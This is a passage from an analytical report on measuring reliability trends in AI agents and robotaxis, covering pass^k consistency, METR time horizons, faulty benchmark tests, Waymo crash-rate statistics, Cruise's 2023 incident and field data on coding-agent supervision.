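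Test conditions also affect consistency. Li and colleagues left random word choice switched on and used simulated users that varied from run to run, so an agent had more opportunities to be inconsistent than in the Princeton study. GAIA's open-ended web searches allow more varied approaches than τ-bench's fixed set of company tools, which Rabanser and colleagues suggest is one reason reliability improved more on τ-bench.

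Researchers could rescore the Princeton runs with pass^5 to see how much of the disagreement comes from the measure, then run the newest models on the same GAIA and τ-bench tasks to see how much comes from the models.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only when an agent is perfectly accurate. They are answering the objection that all these measurements are unnecessary because a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They compare the argument with fairness in classification, where a classifier that never makes mistakes treats every group equally, but this doesn't help in judging one that does make mistakes. They add that agents will probably stay well short of perfect scores because researchers keep designing harder tests as agents improve.

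For a given average success rate, pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task, is highest when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. It is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. At an average of 60%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 8% to 60%. At 90% the range is 59% to 90%, and at 99% it is 95% to 99%. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to repeated success at the levels common in these tests, but a good one once failures are rare.

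Thinkingbox supports the reply for current agents. GPT-5.4 ranks second on pass@1 and GPT-6 Astra fifth, but Astra ranks second on pass^20, well ahead of GPT-5.4. A buyer comparing the two only on average success would have chosen GPT-5.4, which is less likely to succeed on all 20 attempts at a task. The objection is stronger as a forecast, because if an agent's average failure rate on a fixed set of tasks falls to 0.1%, its average chance of passing a task five times in a row must be at least 99.5%.

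The remaining disagreement is about which tasks count. If owners give agents harder work as the agents improve, average accuracy may stay at 60% to 90%, where consistency matters a great deal. On work that stays the same, rising accuracy eventually makes the distinction between accuracy and consistency unimportant.

### A longer record from METR

METR's time horizons cover more years than the repeated-run studies, but they measure average success across tasks, not whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats the same task. The 50% horizon has grown from minutes to most of a day. A longer horizon implies fewer failures on tasks of a fixed length, so the last two columns convert each horizon into a failure rate on one-hour tasks. The conversion uses METR's log-logistic curve with two different slopes: 1, and 0.6, which Zhao fitted to Claude Opus 4.6.

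| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Implied failure rate on one-hour tasks, slope 1 | The same, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 94% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 22% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 16% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 8% | 18% |
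| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | At most 6% | At most 16% |

The first four horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last two come from METR's later measurements. On either slope, the implied failure rate on one-hour tasks fell by more than half between early 2025 and February 2026, which is substantial progress but less than one nine.

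METR has changed how it measures horizons. Its second suite has more tasks than the first, so a change between horizons from different suites may reflect the tasks as well as the agents. In March 2026 METR also corrected the model it uses to estimate horizons, which lowered the estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%. The first four rows predate that correction. In the January data, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so the correction removes at most about a month of progress and leaves the trend intact.

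METR's horizon at the stricter 80% level has also grown. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this horizon was doubling about every four months. That is somewhat slower than METR's January estimate for the 50% horizon, but the two estimates come from different analyses, so the difference doesn't show that the 80% horizon is growing more slowly.

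The record becomes uninformative near METR's limit of 16 hours, and METR described its June 2026 figures, which covered GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. If the published line flattened at that level, the most likely reason would be a shortage of hard tasks. The same suite can still show changes on shorter tasks, where reliability depends on the failure rate.

### Failures that repeat

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of sets. Something about the task that stays the same from run to run must therefore determine many of the results.

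Other tests show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 had a success rate of 43% on the 284 software tasks that Raghavendra and colleagues set. If its chance of success were equal on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on 8% of them, but it did so on 29%. In Thinkingbox, where 20 runs per task leave much more room for disagreement, GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on 75% of tasks, and GPT-5.2 did so on 24%.

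An agent may fail repeatedly because it lacks a skill, misreads the same instruction each time or uses a harness that hides information it needs. Bi and colleagues describe one diagnosis agent that must follow built-in procedures. If the procedure it selects has no step for reading logs, it never reads them, even when they contain the decisive error message. On three mid-tier models, five published agents, most of them built around such fixed steps, named the right component first in 16% to 53% of cases, depending on the agent. Simple harnesses that left the investigation to the model achieved 65% to 77%. The same models could therefore avoid many of these failures with different software around them.

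As failures become more systematic, retries and votes help less, but developers can gain more by fixing failures on particular tasks. If GPT-6 Astra always solved the Thinkingbox tasks that it now never solves, its overall failure rate would drop from 42% to about 13%.

Even when every run of a task has the same result, the agent's chance of success may not be exactly 0 or 1. METR's usual six runs are too few to reveal rare failures, so some of the 83% probably have failures that the runs missed. Because repeated runs of a task tend to agree, they also add less information than runs of the same number of different tasks.

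### When the test is wrong

If a task's grading rejects correct work, an agent fails the task on every run, and so does every later and better agent. The agents' failure rate on the test then appears to have reached a floor.

If a share *q* of the tasks is impossible to pass and the agent fails on a share *f* of the sound ones, the measured failure rate is *q* + (1 − *q*) × *f*. As *f* approaches zero, the measured rate settles at *q*:

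| True failure rate on sound tasks | Measured rate if 5% of tasks are faulty | Measured rate if 48% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 58% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 53% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 48.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 48.1% |

Between the bottom two rows, the agent's true failure rate falls tenfold, but on a test with 5% faulty tasks its measured failure rate drops by less than one percentage point. Plotting the measured rate on a logarithmic chart doesn't solve this, because the line levels off just as it would if the agent had stopped improving.

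The 48% column matches the airline tasks in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so they used only the other 26. Agents can still pass some faulty tasks, for instance by choosing the intended reading of an ambiguous instruction, so the actual floor was probably lower than 48%. Rabanser and colleagues found that all the agents were considerably more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Calibration was also better on the sound tasks, since an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

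Consistency did not reliably improve, which is what we would expect from the formula. An agent that fails a faulty task five times out of five gets a perfect consistency score for it, so faulty tasks can make agents look both less accurate and more consistent.

OpenAI found a similar flaw in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software bugs. In an audit released in February 2026, it examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect agent would score only about 84%.

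Real scores can exceed that limit because a correct repair sometimes happens to match what a faulty test requires. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and a model that has memorized the official repair can pass a test that an equally good new repair would fail. Scores may therefore rise because of memorization or stay flat because of bad tests, so neither trend is strong evidence of how the agent would do on a new bug.

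Tests can also hide failures by being too lenient. Raghavendra and colleagues found that models would have passed the code-reorganisation tasks in their study 60% to 80% of the time if automatic tests alone had decided the result. When further checks covered whether the agent had finished the work, including removing the old code, no model passed more than 39% of the time in the same simple harness. An audit that examines only failed tasks, as OpenAI's mainly did, can't find these errors. Correcting a test after such an audit will usually raise the agents' scores, even if some of their recorded successes are also wrong.

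## How has the reliability of driverless cars changed?

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its crashes and mileage, so outsiders can work out its crash rate. Over 271 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's injury crash rate seems to have fallen a little since September 2025, but the figures are also consistent with no change.

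Waymo's safety hub covers driving on surface streets with nobody at the wheel. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them, at three main levels of severity: any reported injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and a serious injury or death. For comparison, Waymo estimates how often human drivers have such crashes in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

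The table combines the company's first study of driverless miles with its four latest updates. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) dates the second row to the end of September 2025.

| Total driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
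|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million (2023) | 0.41 | 2.78 | 85% | Not compared here | Not compared here |
| 127.2 million (September 2025) | 0.74 | 3.97 | 81% | 82% | 90% |
| 170.7 million (December 2025) | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| 220.6 million (March 2026) | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 million (June 2026) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% | 95% |

The first row is based on only three injury crashes, so its lower rate is weak evidence of a better record than in later rows. Every later figure falls well within the 95% interval for that rate, which runs from 0.09 to 1.23 per million miles.

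### The rate in each block of added miles

Each row includes all the miles before it, so its rate understates a recent change. If Waymo's injury crash rate had halved after September 2025, the cumulative rate for June 2026 would have fallen by only about a quarter. Subtracting each update's crashes and miles from the next update's gives the rate for the added miles alone.

The number of injury crashes follows from Waymo's percentages. In the June 2026 update, Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82.12%. Human drivers would therefore have had 1,024 crashes, and Waymo had 183. The same calculation gives 156 Waymo crashes for the March 2026 update, 122 for December 2025 and 94 for September 2025.

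| Period | Miles driven | Injury crashes | Injury crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Fewer than human drivers | Airbag crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2025 | 127.2 million | 94 | 0.74 (0.60–0.90) | 81% | 0.31 (0.22–0.42) | 3 |
| October–December 2025 | 43.6 million | 28 | 0.64 (0.43–0.93) | 83% | 0.21 (0.09–0.39) | 0 |
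| January–March 2026 | 49.9 million | 34 | 0.68 (0.47–0.95) | 83% | 0.36 (0.21–0.57) | 0 |
| April–June 2026 | 50.7 million | 27 | 0.53 (0.35–0.77) | 83% | 0.28 (0.15–0.46) | 0 |

The January–March row also includes all of Waymo's earlier driving in Atlanta, because the company first added that city in the March update. Without Atlanta, the injury rate for those months is 0.65.

Waymo's injury crash rate was 17% lower after September 2025 than before, which suggests an improvement but doesn't establish one, since the 95% interval runs from 37% lower to 12% higher. The last quarter had the lowest rate, but its 27 crashes are too few to rule out luck.

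Airbag crashes show that a short record can be misleading. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported 34 airbag crashes in the first 96 million miles, or 0.35 per million miles. The rate fell by almost half to 0.19 in the second half of 2025, then rose to 0.32 in the first half of 2026.

The reduction in serious-injury crashes was 85% at 56.7 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, and 91% at 96 million, according to Tangermann's *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It's Almost Comical*. By June 2026 it was 95%. These percentages are based on about two crashes in each of the first two records and three in every later one. The reduction grew because the miles accumulated while the count of serious crashes did not rise after September 2025.

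That may be a real improvement or just luck. If the rate had never changed, there would still be about a 10% chance that all three crashes fell in the first 127 million miles. The count may also be incomplete, since Waymo classifies a crash as serious only from the police report and marks it "unknown" until it has the report.

Figures can also change after publication. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* that Waymo had 45 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, but Waymo later listed 47 on its page for the same period. A revision of one or two crashes hardly changes the injury rate, but it greatly changes a total of three.

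Waymo doesn't divide its record by software version because, it says, smaller blocks of miles would make the comparison with humans less precise. Combining the miles makes sense for testing whether its cars are safer than people, but it doesn't show whether the cars are getting safer.

### A better driver or easier roads?

Waymo's mix of cities changed while its crash rate fell, so the next table uses the same subtraction for each city separately. The figures since September 2025 are approximate because they come from rounded rates.

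| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles, to September 2025 | The same, October 2025–June 2026 | Human benchmark, to September 2025 | Human benchmark, October 2025–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.53 | 2.04 | 1.81 |
| San Francisco | 0.88 | 0.48 | 7.91 | 5.64 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.84 | 2.39 | 2.55 |
| Austin | 0.63 | 0.48 | 3.30 | 3.23 |
| Atlanta (whole record) | – | 0.81 | – | 6.44 |

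Waymo's injury crash rate fell in all four cities with an earlier record. Los Angeles, where the rate is highest, accounted for 20% of Waymo's miles up to September 2025 and 29% of the miles added afterwards. This shift raised the overall rate and hid part of the decline. With the mix of the four cities held constant, the rate fell by 23%, with an interval from 43% lower to 5% higher.

But the streets may also have become easier. Waymo's crash rate fell by far the most in San Francisco, by 45%, while the human benchmark for the places where it drives there fell by 29%. Relative to that benchmark, Waymo improved by about 23%. The benchmark may have fallen because Waymo expanded from the city into quieter Bay Area suburbs, where human drivers crash less too, or because the company revised its human data. The published averages don't separate the two causes.

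Across all cities, Waymo's injury crashes relative to the benchmark were 8% lower after September 2025 than before, with an interval from 31% lower to 23% higher. The estimated fall from the same crashes is 8%, 17% or 23%, depending on how the analyst adjusts for changes in where the cars drive. All three estimates are consistent with either no change or a 30% fall.

The headline figure of 82% is a poor measure of progress because it depends on how Waymo's miles are split between cities. Over the whole record to June 2026, Waymo had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. If Waymo shifted miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles, its overall reduction would shrink even if its cars drove the same as before.

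### Other changes that can look like progress

The human benchmark that Waymo compares its taxis with has changed. In 2024, after about 22 million miles, Waymo reported 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. In October 2024 it raised the human benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, because its taxis spend more time in busy districts than the average driver does. If the taxis' crash rate had stayed the same, the higher benchmark would have turned a 73% reduction into 79%.

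In the same update, Waymo started to count crashes with injuries of unknown severity. Its release notes (Waymo, 2025) list six older crashes added after this and other reviews. The earlier record contained roughly 17 injury crashes, so the additions were enough to cancel most of the effect of the higher benchmark. Both changes made the comparison fairer, but percentages from before and after October 2024 aren't directly comparable.

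Until June 2025, US regulators required companies to report every driverless crash that caused any property damage. New rules exempt many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, so a chart of all reported crashes would show a drop at that point. Waymo stopped comparing such crashes with human ones. It expects no effect on its figures for crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which companies must still report.

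Adding freeway miles could cause another break. The hub leaves them out because Waymo has driven relatively few of them. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would lower the crash rate even if the cars didn't improve.

Many of the remaining crashes also depend on other drivers. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo had 15. Human drivers would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, where one vehicle runs into the back of another, and Waymo had 88. Front-to-rear crashes made up 47% of Waymo's injury crashes up to September 2025 and 48% by June 2026.

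The hub doesn't show how often the Waymo was the car in front, and it leaves out fault on the grounds that fault is a legal question. Journalists at Understanding AI read the reports of 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes over several months of 2025. They judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a wheel came off, which was a mechanical failure rather than a driving error. An earlier Understanding AI article, *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, reached a similar conclusion.

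If that pattern holds, Waymo could make far fewer mistakes without much reducing its crash rate. Suppose other drivers cause 80% of its injury crashes and Waymo can't prevent them. Halving its own mistakes would then cut the total by only 10%, which is too small to detect in the present record. Even if the software kept improving, the crash rate would level off near the rate of crashes caused by other drivers. In practice, Waymo can avoid some of those crashes by braking less abruptly or leaving itself more room, so its crash rate could fall below that level.

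### Who has checked the figures?

Waymo's researchers wrote the two main studies of its crash rates, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, and both passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) uses crashes from federal reports and human crash rates from state records, but its mileage comes from the company. Later updates use the same general method but were not separately peer-reviewed. Waymo publishes the list of crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

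*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The study covers 2021 to 2024, according to Auto Service World's *How many fewer crashes robotaxis had than human drivers*, and excludes minor crashes that a person would probably not have reported to the police. The result supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less than people do, but it is a single average over four years, so it doesn't show a trend. It also isn't comparable with the 82% for injury crashes.

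Waymo's benchmark for injuries also includes crashes that people never report, which it estimates at 32% of the total. Without that adjustment, the reduction in June 2026 would be about 74% instead of 82%. Uncertainty about the adjustment affects the estimate of how much safer Waymo is than human drivers, but it has little effect on the trend as long as people's reporting habits stay the same.

The age of the cars explains little of the safety gap between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's cars are new, while the human benchmark includes old ones, so CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests newer cars as a harder comparison. The reinsurer Swiss Re made this comparison using insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models.

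### Failures that crash rates miss

A driverless car can break a traffic law or block a street without hitting anything. Such failures don't appear in Waymo's crash rate, however dangerous they are. They become public through complaints, videos, investigations and recalls. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update to the whole fleet.

Some fixes seem to have held. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same truck. Both cars had made the same wrong prediction about how the pickup would move. Waymo updated its software and recalled 444 vehicles. In 2024 it updated the software again to address collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, and in 2025 it recalled about 1,200 vehicles over those collisions. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation of them in July 2025.

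Waymo's cars had more trouble with stopped school buses. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district reported that they had illegally passed buses loading or unloading children at least 19 times since August. Waymo updated its software in November and recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December, but the district reported further violations after the update. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, opened an inquiry.

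The failure therefore recurred after the update meant to fix it, but the update may still have made it rarer. If Waymo cars had illegally passed 20 of the 1,000 stopped school buses they met before the update and two of the 1,000 they met after it, the update would have added a nine of reliability, yet videos of illegal passes would still have appeared. The public record doesn't show whether the update helped, because it lacks the number of stopped school buses the cars met before and after.

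Flooded roads also remained a problem after Waymo's first remedy. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into floodwater, which swept it off the road. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in May and restricted driving where flooding was likely while it worked on a permanent fix. Later that month another car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused its service there. The restriction had failed to keep the car away, but the incident isn't evidence about the permanent fix, which wasn't ready.

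Waymo cars also had trouble during a large power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Traffic lights went out, and some of the cars stopped in intersections and blocked traffic. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through thousands of dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent a request for confirmation to a remote worker first, and there were so many requests at once that the answers came late. Waymo then changed its software to give the cars more information about outages. Only an outage of similar size would properly test that change.

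Remote workers at Waymo answer questions about unusual situations but don't normally steer the cars. The company credits them with helping it expand safely. This kind of handover can prevent a failure in a situation nobody has fixed, but the outage showed that a rare event can affect hundreds of cars at once, which limits how well it works. If 1,000 cars each need help for one minute in every 1,000, one worker is busy on average. If a blackout means they all need a minute of help within the same five minutes, the company needs about 200 workers.

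Remote workers' answers make the cars more reliable only if they are quick and correct, and the workers sometimes make mistakes. The NTSB found that in one of the Austin cases, a car prompted a remote worker to say whether the school bus had its signals on, and the worker wrongly answered no.

Driverless cars have also blocked emergency vehicles. In *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, Hawkins describes a Waymo obstructing an ambulance in Austin and points out that such events rarely reach the federal crash data. A patient could die because of a delay even if there is no collision. Waymo's hub counts only crashes, so it can't show whether the company's cars are blocking emergency vehicles less often.

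Nobody publishes a rate for these cases, so they don't reveal an overall trend. Driving more miles in more cities would bring more reports even if a fleet's failure rates were falling. The cases show that new kinds of failure can appear while a fleet's crash rate stays steady, and that some old ones persist after the first attempt to fix them.

### How one collision ended Cruise's service

Cruise, a driverless car company owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival until October 2023. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

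California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state said that the cars weren't safe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Regulators said that Cruise hadn't properly disclosed the dragging when it first described the collision. Cruise stopped all its driverless operations within days and recalled 950 cars. It never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

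In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that before the update a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so Cruise may have been unlucky to have one so early. A fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's does (Waymo, 2026), would have an event that rare every two and a half to 25 weeks on average.

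The collision barely changed Cruise's average number of crashes per mile, so tracking that average would have given little warning. The collision mattered because of what the car did after the impact and because regulators lost trust in the company. Full reliability for a robotaxi service therefore has to include a target for the worst failures as well as one for crashes in general, because a company can meet the general target and still lose its permits over a severe failure.

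### What can Tesla's record show?

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it started to offer some rides without one. It also runs a ride service in the San Francisco area with a person in the driver's seat. Miles driven with a human monitor can't be compared directly with Waymo's miles, because when a monitor prevents a crash, the software has failed but no crash is recorded.

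The larger obstacle is that, as IIHS found, Waymo's competitors don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates. Tesla has also withheld its crash descriptions from the public federal data as confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether its car or another driver caused a crash.

In October 2025 Tesla said that its Austin service had covered more than 250,000 miles. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would average 0.17 such crashes over that distance, so most fleets that safe would have none. Having no injury crashes would therefore be consistent with a service as safe as Waymo's, and nearly as consistent with one several times less safe. Tesla has driven further since then, but without a breakdown of miles by city and by whether a monitor was present, nobody outside the company can tell whether its crash rate is changing.

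### Why disengagement reports mislead

Before driverless services had driven enough miles for anyone to estimate their crash rates, journalists often ranked companies by disengagements. A disengagement happens when a test car's software hands control to the safety driver or the driver takes over. California required companies with test permits to report their disengagements and miles driven every year.

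Waymo reported one disengagement for about every 30,000 miles in 2020 and one for about every 8,000 in 2021, a nearly fourfold increase in the rate. Over the same period, it more than tripled its test miles and did much more of its testing in the busy streets of San Francisco. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the rate rose because the software got worse or because the roads were harder.

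Companies also had some freedom to decide which takeovers to report. Good safety practice can make a company's figure look worse, because a cautious safety driver takes over before a problem develops instead of waiting to see whether the car will cope. A company could improve its figure by repeating easy routes, though it would learn less from them.

Cruise's record is the clearest warning that a falling disengagement rate can miss a serious failure. For 2022 it reported nine disengagements in about 860,000 miles of testing with a driver, or one every 96,000 miles, less than half the previous year's rate. Less than a year later it lost its permits after a failure involving a person trapped under one of its cars. Its test drivers had no reason to practise that situation, so the disengagement rate gave almost no information about it.

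### Is the record too limited to count?

Sceptics argue that Waymo's figures come from easy driving conditions. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that its cars stay on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The five cities in the record get almost no snow, and the hub excludes freeways. The company can also suspend its service in bad weather, and remote workers help when a car can't interpret a situation. On this view, Waymo has kept its failure rate low partly by choosing where and when to drive, so the rate could rise as the service spreads.

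Waymo replies that it compares its cars with people who drive in the same areas. Its cars drive more than four million miles a week, and on city streets they regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles and drivers who run red lights. The company argues that the cars' crash rate would be much higher if they couldn't handle such events.

Atlanta is a small test of whether this performance carries over to a new city. In its first 8.6 million miles there, Waymo had seven injury crashes, or 0.81 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 6.44. The interval is wide, from 0.33 to 1.67, but even its upper end is about a quarter of the human rate. Waymo's first months there didn't bring the jump in crashes that the sceptics' argument suggests.

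The reply is convincing for the streets where Waymo already operates, but not for snow, rural roads or cities less like the current five, because the record includes little or no driving in those conditions. It also doesn't answer the objection about weather. A service that stops whenever a flood threatens will have few crashes in floods, but its passengers won't be able to travel. Comparing its reliability over time requires knowing how many trips it refused or suspended, as well as how safely it completed the rest.

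## How has the reliability of language-model agents in real use changed?

Nobody publishes failures and exposure for language-model agents in real use the way Waymo does for its cars. The nearest equivalents are two series in which AI laboratories tracked their own staff's use of coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers August to December 2025, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers January to July 2026. Success rates rose in both, but an AI model judged each task's success, and people helped the agents as they worked. Most other field data cover how companies supervise agents and how much work the agents produce, which is only indirect evidence of how often they fail.

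### How companies make unreliable agents usable

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed practitioners about 86 such systems. When asked for their top priority in developing agents, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% chose compliance.

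The teams coped mainly by restricting what their agents could do. Of the 60 surveyed agents with data on step limits, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests to medical insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Other agents could read a company's live systems but not change them, or worked in a sealed-off copy until their output had passed rule-based checks.

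Limiting how many steps an agent takes before a person checks its work can make a job far more reliable without any improvement in the agent. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 37% of 100-step jobs on its own. If a person checks the work after every 10 steps, and finds and repairs 90% of the faulty stretches, the success rate rises to 91%, with slightly less than one repair per job on average. A manager who saw only the finished jobs would greatly overestimate the agent's reliability.

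Few of these teams could have measured a trend. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Some mistakes also take a long time to surface. The insurance agent's developers learn of an error only when it costs money or delays a patient's approval. Two teams had a better method, in which a language model rated its confidence in each answer and experts checked the doubtful answers and a random sample of the rest. The random sample lets a company estimate the failure rate among answers that nobody would otherwise have checked.

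Pan and colleagues collected these data between April and November 2025, so they cover a single period, and they come mostly from teams whose agents had reached real users. Anthropic found a similar reliance on people in a sample of nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions that its customers' agents take. About 73% of the calls seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), partly because people can't approve every step of a very long task.

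### The laboratories' own series

Anthropic sorted its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, into four levels of difficulty. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on the hardest level doubled. Over the same months, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Doubling the success rate cuts failures more when the starting rate is higher. A rise from 20% to 40% cuts the failure rate by a quarter, while a rise from 45% to 90% cuts it by more than four-fifths. Both are smaller than the tenfold cut needed to add a nine, such as going from 90% to 99%.

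The two changes are more convincing together than separately. If success had risen because employees helped more, interventions should have gone up. If employees had stopped paying attention, interventions would have fallen, but success on hard tasks probably wouldn't have doubled. The two measures aren't fully comparable, though, because the intervention count covers sessions of every difficulty. Employees also had four more months of practice, and the product around the model kept changing. Because Claude graded its own work, mistakes it couldn't recognise would have counted as successes throughout.

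Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works for customers before it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. These durations show what people are willing to let an agent do, but they are a poor measure of reliability because a struggling agent also takes longer and a better one may finish sooner.

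Interruptions are a poor measure of how often agents fail, for much the same reasons as disengagements in driverless cars. Newer users interrupted Claude in about 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users presumably got better results. They had changed how they supervised, letting the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, and stepping in when something looked wrong. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before they became experienced, which weakens the comparison between the two groups.

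OpenAI had an AI agent classify its researchers' coding sessions by outcome and by how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 at several task lengths. This is better evidence than an overall average because it compares tasks of roughly similar length. But OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which can greatly affect the success rate. For example, if 600 of 1,000 tasks clearly succeed, 100 clearly fail and 300 are uncertain, the reported rate would be 86%, while the true rate could be from 60% to 90%.

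The researchers were also steering the agents. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. If 70% of such tasks succeeded, then fewer than 35% succeeded without intervention. The share that agents could have completed alone would probably be between those two figures, because a researcher may have stepped in to change the request or save time rather than to rescue a failing run. But OpenAI says that agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on complex work.

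In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement doesn't include a success rate for these tasks.

Sceptics draw a less hopeful conclusion from OpenAI's data. In a guest post for the economics blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process, according to the blog's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam mainly asked whether AI could soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and he wrote that answering that would require better data.

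His reading and OpenAI's can both be correct. Suppose success rises from 60% to 75% on one-hour tasks and from 20% to 40% on eight-hour tasks. The agent's 80% horizon, the longest task it completes 80% of the time, is still under an hour, so by that measure it may seem stuck. Yet its failure rate on one-hour tasks has fallen by more than a third. The agent still isn't ready for an owner who needs 80% success on one-hour tasks, but it is getting closer.

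### Why a level success rate can hide a better agent

As agents improve, people give them harder work. OpenAI's researchers increasingly handed over longer and higher-level tasks during 2026. An overall success rate then combines a better agent with more difficult tasks, and the two changes can cancel out:

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are hard | Overall success |
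|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 90% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Second year | 95% | 65% | 50% | 80% |

In this invented example, the agent halves its failure rate on easy tasks and cuts it from 60% to 35% on hard ones, but its overall failure rate stays at 20%. The improvement is visible when the mix of tasks is held constant. On the first year's mix, the older agent fails on 20% of tasks and the newer one would fail on 11%. On the second year's mix, the older agent would have failed on 35%, and the newer one fails on 20%.

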